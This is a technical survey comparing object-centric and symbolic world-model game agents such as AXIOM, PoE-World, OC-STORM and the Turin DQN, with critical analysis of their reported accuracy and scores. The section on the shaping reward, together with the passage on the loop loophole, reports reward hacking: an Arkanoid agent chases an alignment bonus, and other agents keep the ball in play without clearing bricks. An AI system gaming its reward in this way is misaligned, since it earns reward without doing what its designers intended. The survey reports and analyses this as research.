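The first three columns of results cover states from random play that Mind-Studio had not used to write the program. The last column covers only the actions that a language model chose with the help of Mind-Studio's predictions.

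Mind-Studio's main result is that 48.7% of its predictions during planning in Montezuma's Revenge were correct, compared with 0.3% for PoE-World. On random play, Mind-Studio reached only 16%. The planning figure depends heavily on which states and actions the planner picks. With the same program, it was 0% for one of the five planners and 66% for another. Some of this variation arises because accuracy differed by action. The program was right 99% of the time when the player stood still, about half the time when it moved left or right, and at most 1% of the time for up, down and the jump button, so it had learned very little about climbing and jumping.

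### Noise, hidden state and the number of rules

| System | Random outcomes | Hidden state | Size of the learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turin, 2026 | One outcome per rule | None | A few rules per class |
| AXIOM | Probabilities over motions | A counter for absent objects, but no general history | 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters |
| PoE-World | Probabilities for each attribute | Programs can use the full history | Over 4,000 lines for Montezuma's Revenge |
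| OneLife | Probabilities for each attribute | Requires the complete state | Many small laws |
| Mind-Studio | One outcome | Some conditions in the program's logic | One program per game |

AXIOM, PoE-World and OneLife can all represent the random start in Pong that the Turin rules cannot handle. PoE-World and OneLife predict each attribute independently. Suppose a ball is equally likely to move up and right, at (2, −1), or down and left, at (−2, 1). Each horizontal and each vertical velocity then has a 50% probability, but multiplying these gives 25% to each of four combinations, two of which never happen. AXIOM avoids this because it selects both velocities together, as a single motion.

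Mind-Studio's programs always return the same outcome for the same state. Dong and colleagues point out that these programs cannot represent enemies that move or reappear at random, so an action that looks safe in the simulation can still fail in the game.

PoE-World has the most flexible design for handling hidden state. If a brick takes two hits to break, a program can check the history for an earlier hit. AXIOM has no record of that hit, so it could only represent whether the next one breaks the brick as chance.

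The usual alternative to giving programs the full history is to add a hidden variable, such as "number of hits", to the state. Piriyakulkij and colleagues argue that every program would then depend on that variable, so learning a new program would mean revising the others. With the full history, each program can compute what it needs. OneLife doesn't face this problem in Crafter-OO because, unlike an Atari screen, the environment reveals the entire state. Dong and colleagues aim to capture hidden conditions through their program's branches and the order of its steps, although they define its input as only the current objects and the action.

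PoE-World's model is large partly because it learns its programs separately. For Montezuma's Revenge, the model has more than 4,000 lines, compared with under 100 for WorldCoder's. The researchers report that PoE-World's model captured how platforms and ladders restrict movement, whereas WorldCoder's let the player fly around the map. Separate programs are also easier to correct, because PoE-World can delete one or reduce its weight without rewriting the rest. In a single program, a change to one branch can affect everything that runs after it. AXIOM reduces its model's size by merging components, but the parameters are numbers in matrices and probability tables, so the size is not directly comparable with a count of rules or lines.

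### What the language model already knows

AXIOM and the Turin system learn without a language model. Their designers put their own knowledge of games into the built-in assumptions. A language model may add further knowledge if its training data included descriptions, walkthroughs or even source code of a famous game. It can then write a correct rule that the observed play barely supports.

OneLife's instructions leave a lot of room for the model to use prior knowledge. They leave out Crafter's specific rules, but they mention that the exploring model may meet hostile creatures and can craft tools from raw materials. The state contains names such as "zombie" and "iron pickaxe". The prompt for writing laws also allows speculative laws about recipes the model hasn't seen. If such a law never applied during the episode, no observation could change its weight. A correct law for iron tools might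 therefore come more from prior knowledge of Minecraft than from the episode.

One of the printed laws restores the player's health up to a maximum of 20, although the maximum in Crafter is 9. The language model may have taken the number from Minecraft, where the maximum is 20, though a single example can't prove it. WorldCoder made a similar mistake in Montezuma's Revenge, where its program included the ability to fire bullets, which the game doesn't have.

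Researchers can also supply knowledge of the game. Khan and colleagues write that the original PoE-World used more than 30 prompts, each written for a type of behaviour that its designers had identified beforehand. If so, the designers chose what kinds of rule the language model would look for.

Several experiments control for part of this knowledge. The PoE-World paper tests its method on rearranged versions of its two games, with three balls and three opponents in Pong and a new map with extra enemies and ladders in Montezuma's Revenge. The method received no new demonstration, yet it correctly predicted 83% of the attributes of moving objects in the new Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 76% in the original. Remembering the original level's layout would not have helped with the new map, but knowing the rules for ladders, skulls and platforms would have helped, because those rules stayed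 the same.

Dong and colleagues removed the skill file, which contained written hints, and measured how often the program predicted the player's next position in Montezuma's Revenge. Accuracy fell from 46% to 24% with the language model Qwen3-Coder, but only from 31% to 30% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The comparison measures how much the hints helped, not how much each model recalled from training. DeepSeek might have inferred the rules from the play or already learned them in training. The prompt still contained object names such as "rope" and "skull", which could be enough to identify the game.

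A test on Montezuma's Revenge gives some evidence that the step sizes in Mind-Studio's program came from the recorded play rather than from a language model's general knowledge of the game. A language model that predicted positions directly was never right about moving left or right, while the program was right about half the time, so general knowledge was evidently not enough to produce exact positions. The comparison is imperfect, because a language model might know how far the player moves per frame and still make a mistake when it adds up eight frames in text.

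A stronger control would disguise the game and change its rules. Researchers could replace "skull" and "ladder" with neutral labels, make the skull harmless and the ladder deadly, and record new play. A system that learns from the new play should predict the changed rules, while one that relies on memory would keep predicting the original ones. Neither Khan and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues report such a test, so their results don't show which rules the language model inferred from play and which it remembered.

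## Choosing actions from the symbolic state

An agent with a world model can choose its actions by planning, which means simulating several sequences of actions in the model and picking the best. It can instead learn a policy, a function that maps the current state directly to an action. AXIOM and PoE-World plan, while the Turin system learns a policy with a neural network.

### What the Turin network receives

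According to Cardone and colleagues, the DQN's input is a flat vector of class identifiers, positions, velocities and flags for recent events. Ghisolfo describes a simpler approach, in which her program searches the game simulation for all its numerical and true-or-false variables and gives the agent a small subset. These values have no labels, so the network has to learn from experience which ones matter and how they relate.

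She doesn't list the subset. It probably doesn't have a separate entry for each brick, because the same trained network also played versions of Arkanoid with more bricks, and this kind of network has a fixed number of inputs. If so, the agent's input doesn't show which bricks are left.

### Rewards without a game score

The agent's reward is intrinsic, which means that the training program calculates it from changes in the state and ignores the score. Ghisolfo gives the total as

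R = R_event + w₁ R_causal + w₂ R_curiosity + w₃ R_density,

where the weights w set the importance of each term. She doesn't report their values.

R_event rewards the agent for causing events. Cardone and colleagues count an event when an object's property differs from what it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Ghisolfo instead counts any sufficiently large change from one frame to the next. She groups events that happen close together into chains and rewards each chain by a power of its length. With an exponent of 1.5, a chain of four events would earn 8, while four separate events would earn 4. Under her definition, a ball in free flight could produce events even when the agent does nothing, because its position keeps changing.

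R_causal, the causal impact, is the distance between what happened and the null-action prediction:

R_causal = d(actual next state, predicted next state with no action).

Cardone and colleagues say the learned rules supply this prediction. Ghisolfo writes that the comparison "does not rely on symbolic causal models", so it is unclear whether the rules affected the reward in these experiments.

R_curiosity is the prediction error of a separate model, which learns during play to predict the next state from the current state and the action. The agent gets more reward when this model is wrong, so the first bounce off a paddle might give a large reward and the thousandth almost none. Random events would stay unpredictable and keep giving reward, so Cardone and colleagues rescale the error using its recent values.

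R_density is an optional addition that rewards large changes in the whole state, whatever caused them.

### The causal impact of one paddle hit

Neither account gives a formula for the distance d. A simple choice is to add up the absolute differences between the two states.

Suppose the paddle in Arkanoid covers horizontal positions 40 to 49 and its top is at vertical position 90. The ball, treated as a single pixel, is at (49, 88) and has velocity (1, 1). In the next frame it will be just above the paddle's level but one pixel too far right to touch it. If the agent presses the right arrow and the paddle moves 2 pixels, the paddle will reach the ball.

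| Property in the next frame | Agent presses right | Null-action prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's position | (50, 89) | (50, 89) | 0 |
| Ball's velocity | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Paddle's left edge | 42 | 40 | 2 |
| Contact flag | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The causal impact is 3, and none of it comes from the ball's movement. In the learned rules, a contact changes the ball's velocity one frame later. By then, the program makes a new null-action prediction from a state in which the ball already touches the paddle. That prediction includes the bounce, so the bounce adds nothing to the causal impact.

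Moving the paddle 2 pixels while the ball is far away would earn 2, only 1 less than saving the ball. Comparing the two outcomes over two frames would give a better measure. The ball would be at (51, 88) and moving up if the agent had pressed right, and at (51, 90) and moving down if it had not. The ball would then contribute 4 and the paddle 2. If the simulator reversed the ball in the same frame as the contact, the ball would also contribute something immediately.

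It isn't clear whether the paddle's movement earns reward in the Turin system. Cardone and colleagues describe the causal bonus as a reward for changing other objects, which suggests that they leave the paddle out or give it less weight. But their event reward counts a change in any object's position, which would include the paddle's.

If the agent received a reward of 2 in every frame just for moving, these rewards would add up to as much as 200 with a discount factor of 0.99. Losing the ball would end them, so the agent would have a strong reason to keep the ball in play even if the reward function ignored the ball completely. A control agent that receives a constant reward for each frame it survives would help interpret the results, but neither account includes one.

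### Results in Arkanoid

Cardone and colleagues compared four versions of the reward in their 24-brick remake of Arkanoid. They also trained a DQN on pixels, with a reward based on the game score.

| Agent | Games won | Average bricks destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Causal impact | 83% | 21.17 |
| Causal impact and curiosity | 99% | 23.98 |
| Causal impact and event density | 100% | 24.00 |
| Hand-made shaping | 53% | 20.21 |
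| Pixel DQN trained on score | 100% | 24.00 |

Shaping means adding a reward for behaviour that the programmer expects to be useful, in this case keeping the paddle aligned with the ball.

Ghisolfo's thesis has more detailed results, which make the comparison less clear. She trained each agent for up to 5,000 games and saved it at three points: when it earned the most reward, when it did best on survival time, and at the end of training. She then tested each saved agent on 100 games. Her results don't include the 83% agent.

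| Reward | Most reward | Best survival time | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal impact and curiosity | 81% | 77% | 99% |
| With density added | 52% | 100% | 57% |
| With shaping added | 0% | 54% | 53% |
| With density and shaping added | 80% | 100% | 97% |

The 100% win rate for event density comes from the agent with the best survival time, while the 99% and 53% come from the end of training, when the density agent won 57% of its games. According to Ghisolfo, the agent that Cardone and colleagues list as "Shaping Only" also received the causal reward.

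Cardone and colleagues conclude that handcrafted rewards often made performance worse, but they leave out the agent with both density and shaping. In the full results, shaping lowered the final win rate from 99% to 53% without density but raised it from 57% to 97% with density. A saved agent that wins 57% of its games is still a weak player, even if the swings during training reflect "active exploration", as they interpret them. Win rates vary so much within a single training run that a repeat could easily change the ranking of the rewards.

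The experiment supports the claim that an agent can learn to win this game without seeing the score. The agent with causal impact and curiosity lost only one of its 100 final test games.

### How the agent exploited the shaping reward

Cardone and colleagues report that the shaped agent stayed close to the ball to collect the alignment bonus but did not clear the bricks. This is reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to earn reward without doing what the designer wanted. The bonus depends on where the paddle is, so the agent can earn it in frames that don't help it win.

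The clearest evidence is the saved agent that had earned the most reward in training. In testing it won no games, destroyed no bricks and lost the ball within 30 frames. Ghisolfo concludes that it had learned to maximise alignment even if it lost the ball.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. A paddle that is always under the ball never misses it, so an agent that fully maximised alignment should play well. A game of under 30 frames also leaves little time to collect a bonus. By the end of training, the shaped agent was also destroying bricks. Its average of 20.21 implies that it cleared about 16 of the 24 even in the games it lost. Without the formula for the bonus or a record of the paddle's movements, it is hard to know what went wrong.

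The intrinsic reward also has a loophole. Ghisolfo points out that two wall hits earn as much as a wall hit followed by a brick hit. Winning also ends the game and therefore the reward, so the agent has no direct reason to destroy the last brick. When a saved agent trained with causal impact and curiosity failed, it was usually stuck in a loop, keeping the ball in play without hitting any more bricks. The longest of these games lasted about 484,000 frames, over two hours at 60 frames per second. The agent probably wins most games because a ball that stays in play tends to hit every brick eventually.

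### Slower learning

The pixel DQN needed about 100 games to reach this level, while the agent with intrinsic rewards needed about 2,500. Cardone and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't reduce the number of games needed to learn, and that each step may also take more computation.

The comparison doesn't show why the symbolic agent was slower, because the two agents differed in both input and reward. The reward seems the more likely cause, since the score rewards destroying bricks, while the intrinsic reward counts a destroyed brick the same as any other event. Training a DQN on the symbolic state with the score as its reward would separate the two effects.

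The pixel DQN learned quickly, which also suggests that the remake is easy. Its winning games lasted about 1,800 frames, so 100 games of that length come to roughly 180,000 frames. Mnih and colleagues trained their 2013 agents on 10 million frames.

### The original game or a rebuilt one

In the long term, the Turin group aims to turn the learned rules into a playable copy of the game and train the agent inside it. The agent's experience would then come entirely from a model people can read. A diagram in Ghisolfo's thesis shows this design, with a "rule-based simulation" between the rule learner and the DQN.

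Ghisolfo has not yet implemented the rebuilt environment, which she says is "currently defined at the design level", and her agent trained in the original simulated game instead. She adds that the symbolic components "do not directly influence the DQN agent's decisions". The agent's win rates are therefore not evidence that the learned rules are accurate enough to guide play.

She names several obstacles to building the copy, including the order in which rules apply and conflicts between them. For example, a ball may touch two bricks from below in the same frame. If the program applies the bounce rule once for each contact, the ball's vertical velocity changes sign twice and it keeps moving up. The rules would need another instruction to reverse the ball only once.

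### AXIOM's planning

AXIOM uses its learned model for every decision. At each step it simulates many possible sequences of actions, scores them and chooses the best. In slightly simplified form, the score of a sequence π is

score(π) = Σ (expected utility + information gain),

where the sum runs over the simulated steps. The utility is higher when the model predicts more reward. The information gain measures how much the agent expects to learn about which situations lead to which motions and rewards. (The equation printed in *AXIOM* subtracts the information gain, but the text describes it as encouraging exploration, so the plus sign here follows the text.)

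AXIOM computes the information gain from counts of past observations. Suppose it has one count for "the ball bounces here" and one for "the ball passes through", which makes the two equally likely under the model. If the ball then bounces, the gain is ln 2 − 1/2, or about 0.19. With 100 counts for a bounce and one for passing through, another bounce gives a gain of only about 0.00005. Familiar situations therefore add almost no information gain to the score, and the agent gradually shifts from exploring to collecting reward.

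For example, one action sequence might have an expected utility of 0.8 and an information gain of 0.1, while another has a utility of 0.6 and a gain of 0.5. AXIOM chooses the second because its total is higher, at 1.1 against 0.9. Once both gains have fallen to nearly zero, it chooses the first, which has the higher expected utility.

The Turin system's curiosity reward is similar, but the agent receives it after a surprising event, and the DQN learns from it gradually. AXIOM estimates how much it would learn from an action before taking it, so it can go straight to an informative situation.

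Exploring did not always increase the reward within the 10,000 steps of each test. In Bounce, the average total reward was 27 with information gain and 8 without it. But the version without it had a higher average in eight of the ten games, including Cross, where it scored −7 instead of −68. Many of the other differences were small compared with the variation between runs. *AXIOM* explains that pursuing information gain can lead the agent into informative but penalized situations.

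Planning is also slow. On a powerful graphics processor, AXIOM took 252 to 534 milliseconds to plan each decision using 64 to 512 simulated sequences, and 18 milliseconds to update its model. A game running at 60 frames per second shows a new frame about every 17 milliseconds. A trained DQN needs only one pass through a small network for each decision.

### PoE-World's planner

Piriyakulkij and colleagues also search for the action sequence with the highest expected reward. They assume the reward function is known, so their system learns only how the game behaves. It doesn't try to explore efficiently.

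In Montezuma's Revenge, the player needs a long series of correct moves to reach the key. With 18 possible actions, there are about 6 × 10⁶² sequences of 50 steps, too many for the planner to compare. PoE-World therefore plans at two levels. The upper level describes each situation only by which objects are touching. A plan might take the player from a platform to a ladder, then to another platform, and finally to the key. The lower level uses the learned programs to find button presses that produce each new contact.

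This makes the search much smaller, and a person can follow the plan without reading every button press. It also means a small error in the model can ruin the whole plan. If the programs wrongly predict that a jump reaches the next platform, all the later steps depend on a contact that never happens. On the rearranged map, the planner got the key in four of nine attempts, one fewer than on the original map.

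Piriyakulkij and colleagues also trained a neural network inside their learned model, which is close to what the Turin group hopes to do. They used PPO, a common method that adjusts a policy directly to earn more reward, and then continued training in the real game. The pretrained agent beat random play after about 200,000 real steps, while an agent without pretraining needed about a million. With enough training, both reached the same level.

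### Policies that a person can read

A person can read the Turin policy's inputs and its Q-value for each action, but not the reason for those values, because the policy is itself a neural network.

Cardone and colleagues claim that a person can trace the agent's behaviour through events and causal chains. Such a trace can show that the paddle moved, touched the ball and sent it into a brick, but not how the network chose to move the paddle.

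A planner's choice is easier to explain, because the program can save the alternatives it compared and the outcome it predicted for each. A person could see, for example, that AXIOM moved left because it predicted that it would otherwise miss the ball. The explanation is still only as good as the model, and AXIOM may compare hundreds of action sequences for a single decision.

Quentin Delfosse and colleagues introduced SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents), which make the policy itself readable, in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). A SCoBot first turns the screen into a list of objects and their properties. It then uses human-supplied functions to calculate relations between the objects, such as the distance between a ball and a paddle. The design is called a bottleneck because the part that selects actions receives only these named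 quantities.

A neural network first learns to select the actions. The researchers then distil it, which means training a simpler model to copy its decisions. In general, the procedure is to run the network, record the inputs and the action it chooses in each state, and fit a set of if-then rules to these records. For Pong, the result might look like this:

- If the ball is more than 2 pixels below the paddle's centre, move down.
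- If the ball is more than 2 pixels above the paddle's centre, move up.
- Otherwise, stay.

Rules distilled from a network make the policy itself readable only if they choose the actions in its place; otherwise, they just explain the network's choices afterwards. Replacing the network can also reduce performance, because a single action that differs from the network's at the wrong moment could lose a point, so the rules need to be tested separately in the game.

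Researchers could distil the Turin network in the same way, but its inputs would make the rules longer. Its input vector contains the positions of the ball and paddle, but apparently not the distance between them. Rules that compare one input at a time with a fixed threshold would need a separate case for each range of paddle positions. On a screen 160 pixels wide, keeping the paddle within about 10 pixels of the ball would take around 16 cases, whereas two thresholds would be enough if the distance were an input.

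This readability depends on people choosing useful relations in advance. SCoBots also don't learn a world model, so a person can read what the agent will do in a given state but has no prediction of the next state to inspect.

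## Performance in games compared with end-to-end learners

Researchers have compared object-based agents with end-to-end agents in many kinds of games, but with very different inputs and amounts of practice, so scores from different rows of the table below are not directly comparable. BBF, in the first row, is an end-to-end agent that has no world model and learns from unusually little play. The agent in the last row, from *Learning to Play Video Games with Intuitive Physics Priors* (Jaiswal and Srivastava, 2024), sorts objects into five categories, such as harmful moving objects, and learns how to act towards each category.

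| System | Games | Original or remake | Input | Amount of play | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXIOM | Ten Gameworld games | New games in an Atari style | Pixels | 10,000 steps per game | BBF, DreamerV3 | Ahead of both in six games, tied for the lead in two, behind both in two |
| PoE-World | Pong, Montezuma's Revenge | Originals and altered versions | Object list from a hand-corrected OCAtari | A demonstration of under 1,000 frames, then up to 3,000 steps | PPO, WorldCoder, a language model | Best with little play, but still loses at Pong |
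| OC-STORM | 26 Atari games | Originals | Pixels, a few marked frames | 100,000 actions per game | STORM, DreamerV3 and others | Ahead of STORM in 18 games |
| OC-STORM | Six boss fights in Hollow Knight, an action game from 2017 | Original | Pixels, a few marked frames | 100,000 actions per boss | STORM | Higher average return in all six |
| Turin agent | Arkanoid | Remake | State values, apparently from the simulator | About 2,500 games | Pixel DQN | Similar win rate, slower learning |
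| Turin agent | Pong | Remake | State values, apparently from the simulator | Over 5,000 games | None | Survival rises from 1.2 to 13.3 seconds |
| Category agent | Two grid games, a driving game, Space Invaders | Remakes and new games | Object list | 1 million steps | Pixel DQN | Ahead in all four |

PoE-World is the only system in the table that played original Atari games with a symbolic world model, and it played two of them.

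### AXIOM in its own ten games

AXIOM's researchers used a language model to help write the Gameworld 10k games and designed each one so that a person could learn it within minutes. An agent's score is its total reward over all 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs. This total includes the early steps, when the agent has learned almost nothing, so it depends heavily on how fast the agent learns.

The table gives the scores from *AXIOM*, with the standard deviation across runs for the three main agents. The last three columns show modified versions of AXIOM.

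| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | Hand-set interaction distance | No merging | No information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 ± 19 | −90 ± 5 | −114 ± 20 | −76 | −87 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 ± 13 | −1 ± 15 | 14 ± 16 | 34 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 ± 36 | −48 ± 7 | −27 ± 8 | −18 | −34 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 ± 4 | −37 ± 6 | −45 ± 6 | −22 | −67 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 ± 30 | 101 ± 13 | 35 ± 59 | 234 | 165 | 190 |
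| Fruits | 182 ± 21 | 86 ± 15 | 60 ± 7 | 209 | 141 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 ± 18 | −26 ± 12 | −21 ± 10 | 189 | 45 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 ± 20 | 4 ± 12 | 6 ± 9 | 231 | 48 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 ± 45 | 122 ± 20 | 168 ± 83 | 192 | 197 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 ± 9 | −96 ± 17 | −55 ± 17 | −38 | −45 | −43 |

AXIOM's lead is convincing in Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt, where it is much larger than the variation between runs. In Impact, AXIOM leads DreamerV3 by only 21 points, and DreamerV3's scores have a standard deviation of 83, so a repeat of the experiment could easily reverse their order.

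*AXIOM* claims that its agent matched or beat both baselines, BBF and DreamerV3, in every game, but the scores for Cross and Drive contradict this. In Drive, AXIOM scored −49 and BBF −37, with little variation between runs. In Cross, AXIOM scored 41 points lower than DreamerV3.

The modified versions suggest that exploration caused much of this loss. Without information gain, AXIOM beat both baselines in nine of the ten games, including Cross and Drive. With an interaction distance tuned by hand for each game, it beat them in all ten, but that comparison is less fair because the baselines mostly used their published settings. Merging accounts for much of AXIOM's lead in Gold and Hunt. Without merging, its lead over the better baseline fell from 211 to 66 in Gold and from 200 to 42 in Hunt.

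AXIOM's main advantage is that it learns quickly. It often reached most of its final reward rate within 5,000 steps, while the baselines needed nearly all 10,000. In games where a baseline seemed no better than random, longer runs confirmed that it did eventually improve. The 10,000-step totals therefore show which agent learns fastest, and a different one could be ahead after 100,000 steps.

The agents also received frames at different resolutions. AXIOM received full frames of 210 by 160 pixels, while BBF received 84 by 84 and DreamerV3 96 by 96, as in their published versions. An object 2 pixels high in the full frame would be less than 1 pixel high in either smaller one. This could have disadvantaged the baselines in games with small objects, but no test compared the agents at equal resolutions, so the size of any effect is unknown.

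AXIOM is much smaller than both baselines, with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters depending on the game, compared with 6.47 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. It took 270 to 552 milliseconds per step to update its model and plan, two to four times as long as BBF's 135 milliseconds but less than DreamerV3, which took about a second.

### VERSES's claim about Atari

VERSES, the company whose researchers developed AXIOM, also reports almost perfect play in the original Atari game Pong after 10,000 interactions, or about 12 minutes. The agent has a similar design to AXIOM and is described in the company's undated post *Achieving Human-Level Atari Gameplay with Object-Centric Priors and Active Inference*.

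Despite its title, the post gives quantitative results only for Pong. It compares the agent with IRIS using the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs. A few very bad runs would therefore not lower the score. VERSES acknowledges that the results depend on the random seed and calls them work in progress. The company also planned to exclude games with extremely sparse rewards, which would probably rule out Montezuma's Revenge.

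The AXIOM paper leaves Atari to future work, so it cannot confirm the Pong result, which remains a company's preliminary claim about one game. An outside group would need to reproduce the result before it could count as evidence about Atari in general.

### PoE-World in Pong and Montezuma's Revenge

Piriyakulkij and colleagues compared PoE-World with four other agents. One was PPO, the neural-network method they also used for training inside the learned model. Another was WorldCoder, which had the same kind of demonstration and a planner but learned a single program. The other two were a language model that chose moves directly and an agent that acted at random.

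| Agent | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −20.67 | −20.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model | −20.00 | −20.67 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.00 | −18.66 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder | −17.00 | −19.00 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | −12.33 | −13.67 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.00 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World's Pong score of −12.33 corresponds to losing about 21 to 9. It was therefore a weak player, though better than the random agent, which scored almost no points. PPO needed over a million steps to overtake PoE-World.

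PPO is a fairly weak baseline at 100,000 steps, because other end-to-end agents learn Pong much faster. In Zhang and colleagues' Atari 100k results, STORM scored 18 and IRIS 15. The set-ups differ, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but they show that an agent can learn to win at Pong from pixels within 100,000 steps. PoE-World's advantage is that it learns from even less play, using fewer than 4,000 steps including the demonstration.

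In Montezuma's Revenge, the 100 points are for picking up the first key. PPO never got the key, even after 20 million steps, because an agent that explores without guidance almost never makes the long series of correct moves needed to reach it. PoE-World had an important advantage because its planner had the reward function and could plan toward the key from the start. WorldCoder also had a planner and a demonstration but scored 0, so having the goal was not enough without a good model of ladders and platforms.

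Piriyakulkij and colleagues report a score of 100 with no variation between runs, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that plans succeeded in only five of nine attempts. The score probably reflects whether an agent ever got the key, while the success rate counts each attempt. If so, the success rate is the better guide to reliability. Dong and colleagues, who tested PoE-World independently, found that it rarely predicted the player's exact position eight frames ahead in this game.

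The language model did no better than random play in either game. It dates from 2025 or earlier, so its scores are not good evidence about current models.

### OC-STORM in 26 Atari games

OC-STORM tests a narrower question, whether object information helps an agent that still stores its world model in a learned code. Zhang and colleagues report human-normalised scores,

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score).

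In Pong, random play scores −21 and the human reference is 15, a difference of 36 points. OC-STORM scores 21, which is 42 points above random play and 117% of that difference. Plain STORM scores 18, or 108%.

The researchers ran the first four agents in the table themselves, with settings light enough for high-resolution games. The scores for the last three come from earlier publications. Δ-IRIS is a later version of IRIS, and DIAMOND is a world model that generates frames by gradually removing noise.

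| Agent | Mean over 26 games | Median |
|---|---|---|
| STORM | 114.2% | 42.5% |
| OC-STORM | 134.8% | 43.8% |
| DreamerV3, light settings | 106.6% | 33.2% |
| DreamerV3 with object vectors | 119.4% | 42.6% |
| DreamerV3, published | 128.2% | 48.7% |
| Δ-IRIS | 138.3% | 59.4% |
| DIAMOND | 145.9% | 37.3% |

Adding object vectors improved the mean score for both STORM and DreamerV3, which is good evidence that the benefit isn't specific to one design. OC-STORM scored higher than STORM in 18 games and lower in seven. They tied only in Freeway, where both scored 0 and IRIS scored 31.

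The mean overstates how widespread the improvement is, because more than half of its 20.6-point gain comes from one game, Krull. Random play scores 1,598 there and the human reference is only 2,666, so a modest number of points makes a large difference to the normalised score. OC-STORM scored 9,715 and STORM 6,522, a gap of 299 percentage points, which adds 11.5 points to the mean over 26 games. The median rose by only 1.3 points, and OC-STORM was still below the human reference in more than half the games.

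DIAMOND and Δ-IRIS have higher mean scores than OC-STORM on this benchmark, and Δ-IRIS also has a much higher median. OC-STORM needs far less computation, averaging 0.2 days on one graphics card, compared with 1.0 for Δ-IRIS and 2.9 for DIAMOND.

Zhang and colleagues divided the games by whether the segmentation network could consistently find every object that matters for decisions. In the 13 games where it could, the mean rose from 147.7% to 186.2%. In the other 13, it rose only from 80.8% to 83.4%. One would expect this difference if the object vectors caused the improvement, although one game in the first group, Krull, accounts for 23 of that group's 38.5-point gain. The researchers report that their segmentation has trouble with several identical objects and with walls or mazes that don't divide naturally into objects.

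### OC-STORM in Hollow Knight

Hollow Knight has detailed, moving backgrounds. When plain STORM redrew frames from the game, it reproduced the background accurately but left out the player and the boss, so the researchers expected object vectors to help more than in Atari. They trained each agent for about 3.1 hours of play per boss, with three runs, and tested each run in 20 fights.

| Boss | STORM, average return | OC-STORM, average return | STORM, fights won | OC-STORM, fights won |
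|---|---|---|---|---|
| God Tamer | 35.0 | 41.7 | 70.0% | 55.0% |
| Hornet Protector | 28.1 | 32.4 | 66.7% | 100.0% |
| Mage Lord | 19.6 | 28.0 | 5.0% | 48.0% |
| Mantis Lords | 33.2 | 35.2 | 71.7% | 83.3% |
| Mawlek | 36.9 | 37.2 | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Pure Vessel | 8.9 | 15.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

OC-STORM had a higher average return than STORM against every boss, but its win rate was higher against only three and lower against God Tamer. An agent can have a higher average return while winning fewer fights because the reward counts damage to the boss. With four times as much training against Pure Vessel, one of the hardest bosses, OC-STORM won 13.3% of its fights and STORM won 6.7%.

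OC-STORM's improvement over STORM against Mage Lord is large enough to be convincing even with three runs. The main comparison is only with STORM because other researchers have used different bosses, rewards and training limits. The result supports the claim that object vectors help STORM in this game, but it doesn't establish how OC-STORM ranks among other agents.

### Perturbation tests of the Turin agent

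All the scores so far come from agents that trained on the game they played, or could keep learning in it. A perturbation test gives the agent no chance to adapt to changes in the game. Supporters of symbolic models expect these models to have an advantage here, because a rule about a ball and a paddle should still apply when the screen looks different.

Cardone and colleagues made the ball in Arkanoid five times larger, changed the number of bricks and changed the colours. They report near-perfect play after the ball and brick changes and no effect from the colour change, but they don't give win rates for any of them.

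A larger ball probably makes the game easier. If the paddle is 10 pixels wide, a ball 2 pixels wide can touch it from 11 horizontal positions, while a ball 10 pixels wide can touch it from 19. A larger ball also tends to destroy several bricks at once. A smaller or faster ball would be a harder test.

The other two changes may not have affected the agent's input much, because the input probably has no separate entry for each brick and may have come from the simulator without colours. A robust policy could produce these results, but so could a fairly simple one that follows the ball.

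Cardone and colleagues contrast their agent with pixel-based agents, which they describe as fragile, but they don't report how their own pixel DQN performed after the same changes. That would have been a direct comparison. A pixel network might have failed when the colours changed but still managed with the larger ball.

The researchers also trained the agent on their remake of Pong, using the same architecture and reward. In a single run of over 5,000 games, its average survival time rose from 1.2 to 13.3 seconds, or from 72 to about 800 frames. The run shows that the reward can produce learning in a second game. It doesn't test whether the Arkanoid policy transfers, because the agent learned Pong through new training. Without a final score or comparison agent, it's difficult to judge how good 13.3 seconds is. The researchers attribute the slow learning to Pong having fewer events, since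 there are no bricks to hit.

### A direct comparison after changes to the game

Jaiswal and Srivastava tested a DQN trained on images and their own object-based agent on the same altered games. Their agent receives a list of objects in five categories: the player, static objects, helpful moving objects, harmful moving objects, and the player's bullets. It then describes how soon nearby objects could reach it and uses Q-learning, which updates action values as DQN does but doesn't need a neural network.

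The researchers moved objects, changed their colours and sizes, or replaced their images. Neither agent trained on the altered versions. Scores are fractions of the maximum, averaged over 20 runs. Random play scored 0.27 in both games shown here.

| Version | DQN, Space Invaders | Category agent, Space Invaders | DQN, driving game | Category agent, driving game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
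| Positions changed | 0.28 | 0.42 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Colours and sizes changed | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Images changed | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

Changing the colours or images in Space Invaders nearly eliminated the DQN's advantage over random play but had no effect on the category agent. This is a real benefit of the object list, but the design almost guarantees it, because the description the agent uses to choose its actions stays the same as long as each object is put in the right category.

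Changing the enemies' positions was much more damaging. The category agent's score fell from 1.00 to 0.42, and it kept only about a fifth of its advantage over random play. This may be because it had learned timings that worked for the regular rows of enemies in the original game. An object-based input therefore doesn't prevent an agent from depending on the layout it trained on.

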